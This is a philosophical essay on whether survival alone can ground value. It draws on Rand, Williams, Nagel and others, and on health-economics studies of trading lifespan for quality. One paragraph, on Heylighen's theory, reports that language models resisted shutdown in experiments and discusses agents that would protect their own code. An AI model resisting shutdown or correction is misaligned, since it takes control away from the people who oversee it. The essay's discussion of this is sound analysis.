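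Street's main case is Derek Parfit's man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference. He cares about pain in the usual way, except that he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday, so he will choose agony on a Tuesday over a twinge on any other day. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes one of Street's readings, on which the man's preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets what he arranged. On this reading, he looks foolish because his earlier selves arrange suffering that his Tuesday self wants to avoid, not because he treats Tuesdays differently. If his indifference continued through Tuesday, the conflict would disappear, though one might wonder whether a pain he didn't mind at all was still agony.

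A survival-only agent can be divided in the same way. Suppose a man who lives alone cancels his heating in July for the coming winter so that he can buy a slightly safer car. In January he is freezing and would gladly give up the safer car to have the heating back. He gave warmth no weight in July but he does in January, so he is a survival-only agent for only part of the year. A man who stayed indifferent to the cold all winter would not be divided.

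Street's defence helps the doctor more than the clerk. Eccentrics have strange attitudes, but they still take certain things to be reasons. The clerk's problem is different, because he may share the ordinary person's values at home without any of them affecting what he does in the office.

### Making sense of a stranger

We can also ask when an observer is entitled to say that an agent values something. Donald Davidson and David Lewis both held that a person has the beliefs and desires that the best interpretation of their words and behaviour attributes to them. But many interpretations fit the same behaviour. The planner's ban, for example, also fits a wish for quiet corridors. An interpreter who relies only on fit will therefore have far too many interpretations to choose from.

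Davidson narrows them down with a principle of charity. An interpreter has to find a person largely consistent and largely right, in the interpreter's own view, about the world and about what is good. If the interpreter attributed enough absurd beliefs and desires to the person, he would lose his grounds for thinking that the person's noises were speech and the movements were actions. The principle applies to the whole pattern, so any particular belief or desire can still be peculiar.

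Lewis preferred to interpret people as having attitudes that would be reasonable given the lives they have lived. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he wrote that we should take someone to have a basic desire to live a long time, and not a desire to live a long time unless he was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. The second desire might fit everything a man born on a Tuesday has ever done, but Lewis rejected it because it is gerrymandered.

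Survival therefore passes this test easily, and more easily than a saucer of mud does. A man's wanting to live explains why he eats, runs from fires and sees a doctor about a lump. If he wants a saucer of mud, that explains only one request, and an interpreter would still wonder what in his life could have led him to it. He would be easier to interpret if he also kept the mud damp in dry weather, fenced it off from the neighbour's dogs and insured it. We would then have to admit that he wanted it, even if he could still say nothing in its favour.

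The principle of charity gives an interpreter much more reason to attribute a desire for survival than a desire for nothing but survival. If a woman keeps her mother's visitors away, he should assume that she is frightened for her mother before concluding that she sees no value in company. To reach that conclusion, he would have to see her still turning visitors away years after a vaccine had removed the danger. Even then, he might first look for a grudge or a phobia, as Rawls did with the man who counts blades of grass, and settle on indifference only if he ran out of such explanations. Such indifference needs much more explanation in a person who grew up among other people than in an agent whose history contains only mortality tables, since Lewis asks what would be reasonable given the life the agent has had.

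Even a successful interpretation of an agent may not show that the agent values anything. Davidson and Lewis explain what entitles an observer to attribute beliefs and desires. The man of ninety desires to live, but an interpreter who listened to him would have to report that he didn't value survival. To find out that the doctor valued survival, the interpreter would have to consider what she said and felt about the residents as well as which policies she chose.

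### Goals that need not be values

Some claims about single aims, such as Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", don't depend on any of this. Bostrom holds that more or less any level of intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, could in principle go with more or less any final goal. His examples include artificial agents that want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever. He allows some minor exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

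Bostrom does not claim that every goal would be rational. He writes that Parfit may be right that the man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference is irrational, but that the man could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is also compatible with the view that some beliefs about what is good are motivating by themselves, because a very intelligent agent might never acquire those beliefs, or might have other desires strong enough to override them. He also allows for a system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire, provided that someone could build it to pursue any given goal.

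A goal in Bostrom's sense requires much less than a value in Scheffler's or Watson's. A sand counter with no feelings or opinion about sand would have such a goal, and so would the clerk's office. His thesis therefore doesn't support the claim that such agents value what they pursue. Anscombe couldn't refute the thesis by showing that they don't, because it requires only that they could pursue it effectively. Bostrom says he focuses on intelligence because it is the most relevant concept for working out what different systems would do. In the care home, for example, the clerk's ban keeps the families out just as reliably as the doctor's.

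## Whether survival grounds other values or depends on them

The doctor in the care home believes that the residents' survival is good, and that company, warmth and music are good only as ways of prolonging it. Ayn Rand held a similar view about each person's own life. She argued that values exist only because living things can die, and concluded that life is the one thing worth having for its own sake. The philosopher Bernard Williams took nearly the opposite view. He thought that people who seriously ask whether to go on living need something else to live for, because the wish to stay alive can't settle the question by itself.

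The view that survival grounds other values and the view that it depends on them could each be right about one kind of dependence. A person may have to be alive to value anything, and still want to be alive only for the sake of other things.

### Rand's argument, step by step

In "The Objectivist Ethics", Rand defines a value as "that which one acts to gain and/or keep". By this definition, a cat chasing a mouse values catching it, and the mouse values getting away. Huemer, in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, reconstructs her argument in thirteen steps, adding two premises (7 and 10 below) because her conclusions don't follow without them. The first eleven steps come to this:

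1. A thing can be valuable only to some particular entity.
2. It can be valuable to an entity only if that entity faces an alternative.
3. Nothing that isn't alive faces an alternative.
4. So only living things have values.
5. Whatever an entity acts to gain or keep is a value for it.
6. Every living thing acts to maintain its life for its own sake.
7. Living things pursue nothing else for its own sake.
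8. So for each living thing, its own life is valuable for its own sake, and nothing else is.
9. So nothing except life is valuable for its own sake.
10. Everyone should always promote what is valuable for himself.
11. So everyone should always do whatever promotes his own life.

Rand then adds that people can live only by being rational, and concludes that everyone should be completely rational.

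Steps 1 to 4 set out what values need in order to exist. Rand thought that anyone who used the word "value" without reference to a living thing had lost track of its meaning. Moen compares this use to speaking of funerals in a world without deaths. Steps 5 to 9 are meant to show that all other values are for the sake of life.

### Robots, stones and clouds

Rand offered her immortal robot, which has nothing to lose, as support for the claim that only living things have values. But the example takes away both the robot's ability to die and its ability to be better or worse off in any other way.

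Moen separates the risk of destruction from the capacity to feel by imagining two more robots. One will break down unless it takes certain precautions, but it feels nothing. He argues that its precautions would be mere "moving stuff around" and that its continued existence would be of no value to it. The other can never go out of existence but has the full range of human emotions. It would be very sad if its house burned down, so it has a reason not to burn the house. If he is right about both robots, being at risk of destruction is neither necessary nor sufficient for having values.

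Moen's verdict on the robot without feelings is open to dispute, since Rand held that even plants have values. His example of the emotional robot is harder to answer. He also gives an example without robots, in which a patient can pay $5 for an anaesthetic before an operation. If the patient refuses, the nurses will strap him to the bed and the surgeon will wear earplugs, but he will recover equally well. His survival doesn't depend on the choice, yet he plainly has a reason to pay.

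The American philosopher Robert Nozick raised a different objection in "On the Randian Argument" (1971). According to a summary quoted on Check Your Premises, the Ayn Rand Society's blog, the robot example assumes that nothing can harm a non-living thing, which is the point in dispute. Real robots break, sometimes through their own failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010) concludes that the example shows at most that indestructible things have no values, whereas Rand needed a claim about things that aren't alive. Huemer points out that fires destroy houses, and that a cloud has to absorb more water to go on existing.

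Harry Binswanger, an associate of Rand's, answered Nozick in a 1977 letter, which Check Your Premises has published. Binswanger imagines an indestructible robot that gathers stones into piles and leaves footprints as it moves. He asks what could make the piles its goal and the footprints a mere effect, and answers that only a benefit to the agent's life could. A heartbeat, for instance, both circulates blood and makes a noise, and we call circulation its function partly because circulation keeps the animal alive.

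Another way to tell the robot's aims from its side effects is to see what it restores. If it rebuilds piles that someone has kicked over but never replaces footprints that someone has swept away, that is good evidence that it aims at piles. The same test works for the heart, which beats faster when blood pressure falls but doesn't compensate when a broken stethoscope makes it harder to hear. The test ignores the goals of the robot's designers, as Binswanger asks his readers to do, and would give the same result if lightning had assembled the robot. A robot with an aim like this might still value nothing on the stricter accounts of valuing in the previous section, but Rand's own definition requires only that it act to gain or keep something.

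### From "values need life" to "only life has value"

Moen accepts that life makes values possible, that living things stay alive by valuing, and that values exist only in relation to living agents, but he denies that this makes life the ultimate value. Nobody can recover from flu without having had it, but that doesn't make flu worth having, let alone the only thing worth having. A necessary condition of something good may be valuable as a means or not valuable at all.

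Rand's argument therefore needs the claim that life is the only thing living things pursue for its own sake. Huemer finds no defence of this claim in her essay, and it seems false of people, many of whom want happiness for itself. Rand herself often complained that people were bent on destroying themselves, which would mean that survival was not their only ultimate goal.

Huemer also finds the word "value" ambiguous, since it can mean either what a person believes to be good or what is good. If Rand meant what people believe to be good, it is roughly true that whatever they act to gain is a value for them, but this supports only a claim about what living things happen to want. If she meant what is good, it follows that cigarettes are good for a smoker because he goes out to buy them.

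Even a reader who accepted that life alone is valuable for its own sake could reject Rand's egoism. Huemer imagines an altruist who accepts her proof and switches from promoting other people's pleasure to promoting their lives. The doctor in the care home could respond the same way. To rule out this response, Rand needs the premise that everyone should promote only what is valuable for himself, which is very nearly the egoism she set out to prove.

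Some of Rand's followers have tried to show that rejecting life as the ultimate value is self-defeating. Nathaniel Branden argued that anyone who acts relies on being alive, and so contradicts himself if he doesn't take life as his standard. Moen replies that consistency only requires the person acting to value life to some extent. A hedonist, who lives for pleasure, can abhor death because it would end his pleasures. If declining to make life one's ultimate end meant choosing death, then declining to make pleasure one's ultimate end would mean choosing pain, and the hedonist could accuse Rand of choosing pain.

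Irfan Khawaja compared the choice to live with the principle of non-contradiction, which people have to use even when they argue against it. But someone can argue that friendship matters more than survival without treating survival as his ultimate end, because he only needs to be alive while he argues.

Nozick asked why a person who chooses to live should not adopt some other ultimate end, such as the greatest happiness of the greatest number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the only answer open to Rand is that any other end would lead to death if followed consistently. This seems doubtful, since a nun who lives for the glory of God still eats and, as Moen remarks, Kantians and utilitarians seem to stay alive. Their principles might occasionally require them to die, as when a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his friends, but this counts against those principles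 only if we already assume that survival comes first.

Rand didn't think anyone had a duty to live. In her view, moral requirements apply only to people who choose to live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a suicide bomber would then do no wrong by killing others. It adds that most people never make such a choice, because hunger, thirst and the desire for pleasure and security lead them to go on living by default. If Rand replied that people *ought* to choose life, she would be assuming a value her argument was supposed to establish.

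### Bare survival or a life worth living

Rand wrote that by survival she meant man's survival "qua man", the kind proper to a rational being over a whole lifetime, and not "momentary or a merely physical survival". In a letter of 1936, she preferred a swift death to "the inconceivable horror of a living death", a preference that an agent valuing only survival could not share.

Huemer asks what makes one kind of life more proper to a rational being than another. If the standard is something other than survival, then survival isn't the only ultimate value. If it is survival, the proper life is whichever lasts longest, and Rand has no grounds to object to a long living death. And if a proper life is just one that is proper to a rational being, she has explained nothing. Moen adds that people must live as human beings in one obvious sense, since a man who tried to live like a snail or a hippopotamus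 would die. But this rules out only impossible lives, and Rand wanted to rank the possible ones.

Ho (2017), in *A Defense of Egoism*, accepts the consequence that Rand avoids. He argues that every living thing's only end is to survive, that reproducing and helping others are not part of that end, and that human well-being consists in survival alone. This removes the ambiguity but is hard to reconcile with two of Moen's examples. In one, a prisoner who will be executed at noon tomorrow may choose a lethal injection, which takes ten minutes, or crucifixion, which takes two days. If well-being is survival and more of it is better, he is better off choosing crucifixion, which lets him live 288 times as long after noon. In the other, a man has a disease that will kill him in two years, almost painlessly until the last few days. A medicine would give him two or three more months, but it would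 cost three quarters of his salary and make him constantly nauseous. Moen thinks the man should refuse it if the poverty and nausea are bad enough.

Moen has already fixed how long each option lasts, so a defender of survival cannot reply here that misery shortens lives. That reply is often available in other cases, such as the care home, where isolation may shorten lives. Here the defender must either say that crucifixion would be better for the prisoner, or include more than duration in the idea of survival, which raises Huemer's question again.

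Moen offers Rand a reply from her own writing. She wrote that happiness can be the *purpose* of ethics but not its *standard*, which is life. The purpose makes the effort worthwhile, and the standard guides people's choice of actions. Rand thought that emotions follow from the values a person already holds, so choosing values by what pleases him would be circular. He might become happier by aiming at something else, as an archer aims above the bull's-eye to hit it and a jogger who wants to be healthy thinks about reaching the top of the hill. Moen suggests that people may likewise become happy by aiming at life, though he says that psychologists would have to settle whether they do.

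A person who used life as a standard in this way would usually behave much like a survival-only agent, but the two would differ over the nauseating medicine, which prolongs life without making it happier. An archer who aims high at sixty metres lowers his aim when he walks up to the target. Similarly, someone who wants to live for the sake of happiness has reason to stop aiming at life once it no longer leads to happiness. Moen's solution keeps life as a guide to action but takes away its final value. It also excludes some agents, because he thinks that a being for whom happiness was no better than suffering would not enter the realm of values at all.

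### Values in a body that has to keep going

Other thinkers, including the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), have derived value from the effort of staying alive without relying on Rand's robot. A stone lasts by keeping the same matter, whereas an organism constantly replaces its matter and lasts only while it goes on doing so. It has to achieve its existence and could lose it at any moment. Jonas concluded that an organism is concerned with its own existence in a way that a machine is not. A torpedo that steers towards its target still exists when it is switched off, but an animal that stops all its activity is dead.

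The view that values belong to things that must act to keep existing improves on the idea that they belong to whatever can be destroyed. A house can burn down, but it doesn't have to do anything to remain a house. A candle flame is a harder case because it lasts only by drawing in wax and air, yet few people think it cares about going out.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, tries to explain what the flame lacks. He begins with "autopoiesis", the process by which a living thing keeps making its own parts. External forces drive a flame or a river, whereas evolution has given organisms an internal drive to maintain and repair themselves. Whatever helps this process is good for the organism and whatever hinders it is bad, so even a cell membrane draws a primitive value distinction when it lets in food and keeps out poison. Natural selection then adds what the psychologist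 Donald Campbell called "vicarious selectors", internal mechanisms that reject a harmful action before it can kill. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry because of its taste, before the berry can poison it.

This account traces values back to self-maintenance, but it describes an organism quite unlike the care-home planner. Heylighen writes that the selectors never combine into a single utility function. Pain, taste, curiosity and attachment each handle part of the problem on their own timescale, and in people they compete for attention in something like a discussion. An animal that calculated how each berry would affect its life expectancy would often starve or be poisoned before it finished.

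Selection can give a creature ends that no longer serve their original function. People probably like sweetness because sweet things fed their ancestors, but many now buy sweeteners that contain no calories. This history explains why people like sweetness, but it doesn't show that they like it as a means to a longer life. Similarly, if love and curiosity arose because they helped people survive, a person can still want them for their own sake.

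Survival wasn't the only thing that mattered in evolution. Huemer points out that natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of an organism's genes. Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die within weeks. If the process that shaped a creature's values also determined its ultimate goal, the salmon's would be spawning, and ours would have more to do with descendants than with long life. Heylighen always mentions growth and reproduction alongside survival, so his theory doesn't put survival first.

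Heylighen also applies the theory to large language models, which he thinks have "acquired preferences" but no inherent values. They don't make their own components, and they rely on a data centre's staff and equipment to keep the electricity on. Developers and users select them for being useful, so he thinks they lack the drives for self-preservation and dominance that would make them want to overpower people.

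The difference in origins doesn't settle how such a system will behave. Ring and Orseau's survival agent, which they defined by its code, has no metabolism but would still protect that code. A system may also protect itself to finish a task, which is one possible explanation for why language models resisted shutdown in experiments. Heylighen rejects the general argument that intelligent agents will tend to preserve themselves as a means to other goals, because no physical computer could calculate a realistic utility function over every possible outcome. But a system doesn't need to calculate one to infer that it can't finish a task after someone switches it off. His theory is a better reason to doubt that a language model values its own survival than to expect that it will never act as if it does.

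### What people want to be alive for

Williams's essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) takes its title from an opera by Leoš Janáček. An elixir has kept the opera's heroine, Elina Makropulos, at the age of 42 for three hundred years. She refuses to take it again because everything that could interest a woman of her character has already happened to her.

Williams explains what she has lost by distinguishing two kinds of desire. Conditional desires are for things a person wants on the assumption that he will be alive. Teaching notes from Pomona College list breathing, sleeping well and not being in pain as examples. Wanting to be free of toothache tomorrow gives a man no reason to be alive tomorrow, since he won't have toothache if he is dead. Categorical desires do give a person a reason to be alive. They might include the desire to bring up a child, travel the world or finish a book.

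Williams argues for the distinction by considering someone who thinks rationally about suicide and decides to go on living. He says that whatever desire leads this person to go on can't depend on the assumption that he will be alive, because it settles whether he will be. Gorman quotes this passage from another of Williams's essays in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*.

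Suppose a man's only desire is to be warm if he is alive. He ranks being alive and warm above being alive and cold, but his desire doesn't determine where he ranks being dead, so it gives him no reason to live. An agent that values only its own survival does have a reason to live, because it ranks both of those outcomes above being dead, but it is indifferent between them.

The desire to stay alive is itself categorical by Williams's definition, and he calls it that. He asks whether it could be a person's only categorical desire, and answers "perhaps 'no'". Once the person is calculating whether to go on, the bare desire to stay alive has to be "sustained or filled out by some desire for something else". Williams grants that people have an instinctive drive to preserve themselves, and that humanity would die out if this drive weren't stronger than the reasons people can give for living. He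 also allows the "something else" to be minimal, perhaps just the desire to have more desires in future and to satisfy them.

An agent that assigns 1 to being alive and 0 to being dead can easily calculate whether to go on living, so it isn't obvious why the bare desire to live can't sustain the calculation. Williams must therefore mean something more than comparing utilities. A person contemplating suicide is asking whether to go along with his desire to live, and "because I want to" just repeats the desire he is questioning.

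A defender of survival can reply that the reasons for any final end eventually run out. If a father keeps asking himself why he wants his daughter to be happy, he too will end up with nothing to add. But he can at least say what he sees in her happiness, while the man of ninety who takes his tablets out of animal panic can say nothing in favor of staying alive. The doctor is in a better position than the old man because she sincerely thinks it is good to be alive. Williams's argument gives her no reason to change her mind unless there is some separate reason to doubt that mere survival is good.

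### Twenty years in a coma

In "Death" (1970), the philosopher Thomas Nagel gives a reason to doubt that people value biological life for its own sake. He thinks that almost everyone would be indifferent, other things being equal, between dying immediately and falling immediately into a coma, then dying twenty years later without waking up. The coma adds twenty years of biological life, so people who valued such life for its own sake should prefer the coma at least slightly and be willing to give up something for it.

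Nagel had no survey to support his claim that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma now, then dying twenty years later without waking. Some people would surely choose the coma, for religious reasons or in case the doctors were wrong, but those reasons depend on something besides twenty more years of unconscious survival. If Nagel is right about everyone else, they place no value on surviving unconscious.

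The coma example doesn't show that people care only about their projects, because a planner that counted only conscious residents would also be indifferent between the coma and immediate death. To test whether people value conscious survival, we would have to compare death with twenty years awake with nothing in particular to do. Nagel himself thought that experience has positive value in addition to the value of what people experience, so he held that life can be worth living even when the bad things in it outweigh the good, as long as it isn't by too much.

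This position lies between Rand's and Williams's. A person who held it might want to live through the twenty empty years for their own sake, but he would still prefer interesting years. He could also refuse crucifixion, because two days of agony might cancel the value of being conscious. He isn't a survival-only agent, because he gives some final value to conscious survival and some to other things.

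### Projects for the sake of living

Harry Frankfurt agreed with Williams that people need things to live for, but disagreed about whether survival grounds these values or depends on them. In "On the Usefulness of Final Ends" (1992), he argued that final ends are useful as well as valuable in themselves, because they give people something worth doing. Without them, a person would have no reason to do one thing rather than another and would sink into boredom. He thought that a very bored person's attention slackens until one thing hardly stands out from another, and that if this went far enough, no active mind would remain. He therefore saw the dislike of boredom as a form of self-preservation, though of the mind rather than the body.

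By this standard, survival can sometimes be a useful final end. A castaway who wants only to stay alive has plenty to do, because he has to build a shelter, catch fish and watch the weather. But suppose he moves into a sealed room where machines feed him and nothing can harm him. He has then achieved his aim as completely as anyone could, and he has nothing left to do. A survival-only agent therefore has less to do as it becomes more successful.

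In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2006), Frankfurt argued that people usually want worthwhile projects because they intend to go on living and would rather not be bored. He was rejecting Williams's view that people want to live because they have projects. Frankfurt thought people love being alive because natural selection made them that way, not because they examined life and found that it deserved their love. On his view, what people can't help loving gives them reasons, so the wish to live needs no further desire to support it.

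Williams had already allowed for an instinct of self-preservation, so he and Frankfurt could both accept that many people keep going through years without a project. They disagree about whether that instinct can give a reason to someone who has begun to doubt it. Frankfurt's view seems right about most people most of the time. It helps Elina less, since Frankfurt can tell her only that she has lost something other people have. Neither view supports a person who wants only to survive. Williams thinks such a person lacks a reason to go on, and Frankfurt thinks the person will need other ends to avoid boredom.

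### Taking up chess in order to live

If people need interests to live for, a man who badly wants to live might try to acquire some. Suppose he takes up chess because he has read that hobbies keep people going. Gorman argues that chess can't give him a reason to live if it interests him only as a way of having one. His interest would be like a passenger's "interest" in finding her seat on a plane, which depends entirely on her wanting to get to London. To give him a reason to live, his interest in chess would have to grow out of things he already cares about. He might still come to love chess once he had started, and he would then have a real interest, whatever his reason for starting.

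The planner could face this problem in the care home. If residents with hobbies live longer, it will buy chess sets without caring whether anyone enjoys the game. But perhaps only the residents who play for enjoyment live longer. The planner would then have a reason to want them to care about something besides survival, although it cares about nothing else itself.

Mitchell-Yellin reports two points from Connie Rosati's reply to Williams. The first is that the same aim can be the object of either a categorical or a conditional desire. One writer wants to stay alive to finish her book, while another wants to finish his if he lives long enough. So a list of someone's projects doesn't show which of them, if any, make him want to stay alive. Rosati also suggests that valuing human existence can itself give people reasons that don't depend on their desires. If so, a woman whose projects have all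 ended may still have a reason to live. But that reason would be compatible with any number of others, and would not make company or warmth worthless.

Mitchell-Yellin proposes that values sustain a life better than desires do. It makes no sense to keep wanting to get a watch one already has, but a person can keep valuing it, and will want to look after it for as long as it exists. The desire to protect something is rarely satisfied permanently, and it normally gives the owner a reason to stay alive. An exception would be a watch in a bank vault that a trustworthy oracle promised would always be safe.

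Survival is open-ended in the same way, since nobody ever finishes staying alive. Elina is supposed to have run out of things to want, and that could not happen to a person who valued survival. But a person can also lose interest in living while still having desires. Mitchell-Yellin thinks the best reading of Elina's case may be that she still has her old desires and no longer identifies with them. A person could stop identifying with the desire to survive as easily as with any other, and the man of ninety already has.

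These arguments are about people. Williams says he is drawing on "facts about human desire and happiness and what a human life is", and Gorman reads his claim that everyone would eventually run out of interests as a claim about human psychology. She thinks even that claim is too strong, because a few people with unusual characters might enjoy living for ever, though nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. An agent that couldn't be bored and never wondered whether to go on would be even more unusual, but nothing in Williams's essay shows that it is impossible or irrational. The possibility of such an agent is still no evidence that survival alone could keep a human being going.

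Williams's question is also about a person's own life, so it affects the doctor less than it would a recluse who lived only to prolong his own. Her desire that the residents should live is a categorical desire for something other than her own survival, and it gives her a reason to go on living. The residents have to answer the question for themselves. If Mrs Evans in Room 12 wants to go on living chiefly so that she can see her daughter, a doctor who keeps the daughter out to prolong Mrs Evans's life takes away her main reason for wanting to live.

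## How length of life is weighed against its quality

Mrs Evans wants to live mainly so that she can see her daughter, but we can't tell from this how much risk she would accept for a visit. Health economists ask people how much of their remaining life they would give up to make the rest better. They usually ask about illness and disability, though the same questions would work for visits.

### Trading years or risks for health

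In the time trade-off, an interviewer asks someone to compare ten years in some state of health, followed by death, with a shorter time in full health. The interviewer varies the shorter time until the person finds the two equally good. The weight of the state is that shorter time divided by ten years. In an example from *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?* (Stalmeier and Roudijk, 2024), a respondent is indifferent between seven years in good health and ten in a wheelchair, which gives life in a wheelchair a weight of 0.7.

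The standard gamble uses a risk of death where the time trade-off uses lost years. A state's weight is the probability p at which a person is indifferent between staying in that state for certain and having a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills her at once. The two methods can give different weights. Someone who would give up two of her ten remaining years might still refuse a 20% risk of immediate death, and the gamble would then give her state a higher weight.

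A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year multiplied by one of these weights. Full health counts as 1, a state as bad as being dead counts as 0, and anything worse is negative. The total for a life is

QALYs = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + …,

where each t is the time spent in a state and each w is that state's weight. Suppose one treatment gives a patient six years at a weight of 0.5 and another gives her four years at 0.9. The first is worth 3 QALYs and the second 3.6, so a doctor who goes by QALYs recommends the second. An agent that counts only years recommends the first.

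The same calculation applies to the ban on visits. If a year with visits has a weight of 1 and a year without them has a weight of w, allowing visits scores 188 and banning them scores 189w. The ban scores higher only if w is above 188/189, or about 0.995. So if the average resident would give up more than two days of a year to have visits for the rest of it, the ban does more harm than good by this measure. The planner gives both kinds of year a weight of 1, so it doesn't take this trade-off into account.

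### When the exchange rate changes with time

The QALY sum assumes a constant exchange rate between time and health. Someone who would give up two years out of ten to escape a condition should also give up four out of twenty, and ten weeks out of fifty.

Sutherland, Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues (1982), in *Attitudes Toward Quality of Survival*, tested a related assumption, that people always want to live longer whatever their health. They asked health professionals to imagine living for various lengths of time in various states of health. More of them preferred immediate death when the time was longer or the state was worse. The respondents seemed to have a "maximal endurable time" for a bad state, after which living longer made things worse.

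Suppose a man prefers three months in severe pain to dying now, but also prefers three months in severe pain to three years of it. No fixed weight for severe pain can represent both preferences, because the first requires a positive weight and the second a negative one.

Peasgood, Carlton and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, found the same pattern in almost half of the 21 Australian adults they interviewed. The point at which these people began to want less time in a very poor state ranged from three months to two years. But some of them may have preferred a few weeks in a bad state to immediate death even though they thought the weeks themselves would be dreadful. Most of the participants valued the last weeks of life because they could say goodbye, put their affairs in order and pass on their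 computer passwords.

The interviews show that the assumption fails even among people who have thought about their answers, though twenty-one interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are in Australia. A health service can still use QALYs as an approximation, which will be most accurate for health states that are neither very bad nor very long-lasting.

### What patients would give up

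In the early 1980s, patients with one advanced form of cancer of the larynx had to choose between a better chance of survival and their voice. About 60% of those who had the larynx removed were alive three years later, but they had lost normal speech. Radiation preserved normal or nearly normal speech, but 30 to 40% survived that long. In *Speech and survival*, McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) interviewed 37 healthy volunteers (12 firefighters and 25 executives) and calculated that about 20% would choose radiation.

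If only survival to three years matters, and life with a voice has a weight of 1 and life without speech a weight of w, surgery is better than radiation when 0.60w is greater than 0.35, which means w is above about 0.58. By this estimate, the volunteers who chose radiation gave life without speech a weight below 0.58. An agent that valued only survival would choose surgery even if radiation gave a 59% chance of surviving three years.

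Wise, Fried and colleagues pointed out in *Speech and Survival*, an exchange of letters about the study, that none of the volunteers had cancer. The objection was fair, but a later study that asked patients got a similar answer. In *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life*, 20% of patients were willing to accept a shorter life to keep their voice or their earlier quality of life, while 46% of the professionals who looked after such patients thought their patients would be willing.

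Very old people in hospital are also less willing to trade length of life for better health than others expect. In *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) used a time trade-off with 414 patients at four American medical centres. On average, the patients judged a year in their current health to be as good as 9.7 months in excellent health, a weight of 0.81, but their answers varied widely. More than two thirds would give up at most one month of the twelve for excellent health, while 6% would prefer two weeks or less in excellent health to a year in their current health.

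Only 31% of the whole group rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, so most of the patients who refused to give up more than a month can't have thought their lives nearly perfect. Tsevat and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.28) between that rating and the time trade-off, and that patients who would trade less time were more likely to want resuscitation. The weights therefore seem to measure how much people want to go on living as well as how good their health is.

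Tsevat also suggested to the press, as an explanation, that people get used to conditions they once thought unbearable. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, he had earlier put the question to patients with HIV or AIDS. Many refused to trade, and their answers stayed stable as the disease progressed. The patients over eighty who survived another year were slightly less willing to trade than before.

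The answer also depends on what the question asks. In *Trading years for perfect health*, Ayalon and King-Kallimanis (2010) analysed a national survey of older Americans and found that respondents equated ten years in "imperfect health" with only 6.86 years in perfect health. Respondents had to decide for themselves how bad "imperfect" was, whereas Tsevat's patients were judging their own health.

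### States that patients call worse than death

Between July 2015 and March 2016, Rubin, Buehler and Halpern asked 180 seriously ill patients in a Philadelphia hospital to rate various conditions on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death". HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients* reports that 68.9% rated bowel and bladder incontinence as equal to or worse than death. The figure was 67.2% for needing a breathing tube to live and 53.9% for needing round-the-clock care. However, more than 70% rated life in a wheelchair as somewhat or much better than death.

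If these answers are right, a planner that always keeps such patients alive is doing many of them no good. But Rubin doesn't think we should take the answers literally. In *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a blog post on the website of CHIBE, a health economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania, she notes that each question named a single problem, which may have led patients to overlook everything else in their lives. Most of them were also imagining a condition they didn't have, and people are poor at predicting how they will adapt. According to the Pennsylvania Gazette, none of the patients had any limit on life-sustaining treatment in their records. Their answers may still be sincere, since someone who dreads a breathing tube may never have told a doctor.

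Such judgements also change. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a study that questioned fifty older people twice, between five and sixteen months apart. Their views of which states were worse than death were only moderately stable. A patient who signs a refusal of treatment may therefore disagree with it six months later, which is a reason to ask her again if she can still answer.

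### People who won't give up a day

Suppose one resident of the care home has no complaints and another is in constant pain, and neither would give up a single day of life for better health. Each would accept no fewer than ten years in full health in exchange for ten years as they are, so the time trade-off gives both their states a weight of 10/10, or 1. If they also refuse every risk of death, the standard gamble gives the same result. A weight of 1 can therefore mean either that a person's life is perfect or that she refuses to trade. If someone refuses every trade, all her health states have a weight of 1, and her QALYs equal the number of years she lives.

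Few people refuse every trade of lifespan for better health. An online survey of mental health service users, professionals and the public, *What utility scores do mental health service users, healthcare professionals and members of the general public attribute to different health states?*, recorded refusals in 12% of time trade-off answers. About 20% of participants refused to give up any time to escape the side effects of medication, but only 5% refused when the condition was psychosis. Five people refused to give up time for any condition, and seven gave up the maximum number of years for every condition.

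Even people who say they put length of life first will usually give up some years for better health. In *"Married with children": the influence of significant others in TTO exercises*, 468 respondents said they would rather live longer in imperfect health than have a shorter life in perfect health, yet they gave up an average of 5.15 years to avoid the worst of three conditions. The 599 who preferred the shorter, healthier life gave up an average of 6.00 years. Saying that length matters more was therefore evidence of valuing years of life somewhat more highly, not of refusing to trade them.

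People who refuse to give up years of life for better health often have reasons that a survival-only agent couldn't have. The patients interviewed for *Reporting and valuing one's own health* wanted to spend time with their families and see their children grow up. One said that, because of the children and grandchildren, it would be very selfish to choose five healthy years over ten with diabetes and impaired sight. This patient wants the extra years out of love for the family, and might accept the trade without them.

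Stalmeier and Roudijk reviewed earlier studies and found that in 19 of 23, people with advantages such as a spouse, children, a job or a longer education gave up fewer years of life for better health. They propose that these advantages raise self-esteem, which helps protect people from the fear of death, and that people who are better protected put more value on prolonging life. Their theory predicts the direction of most of the findings, but so does the simpler explanation that people with families want more time with them. They don't claim to have ruled out such explanations.

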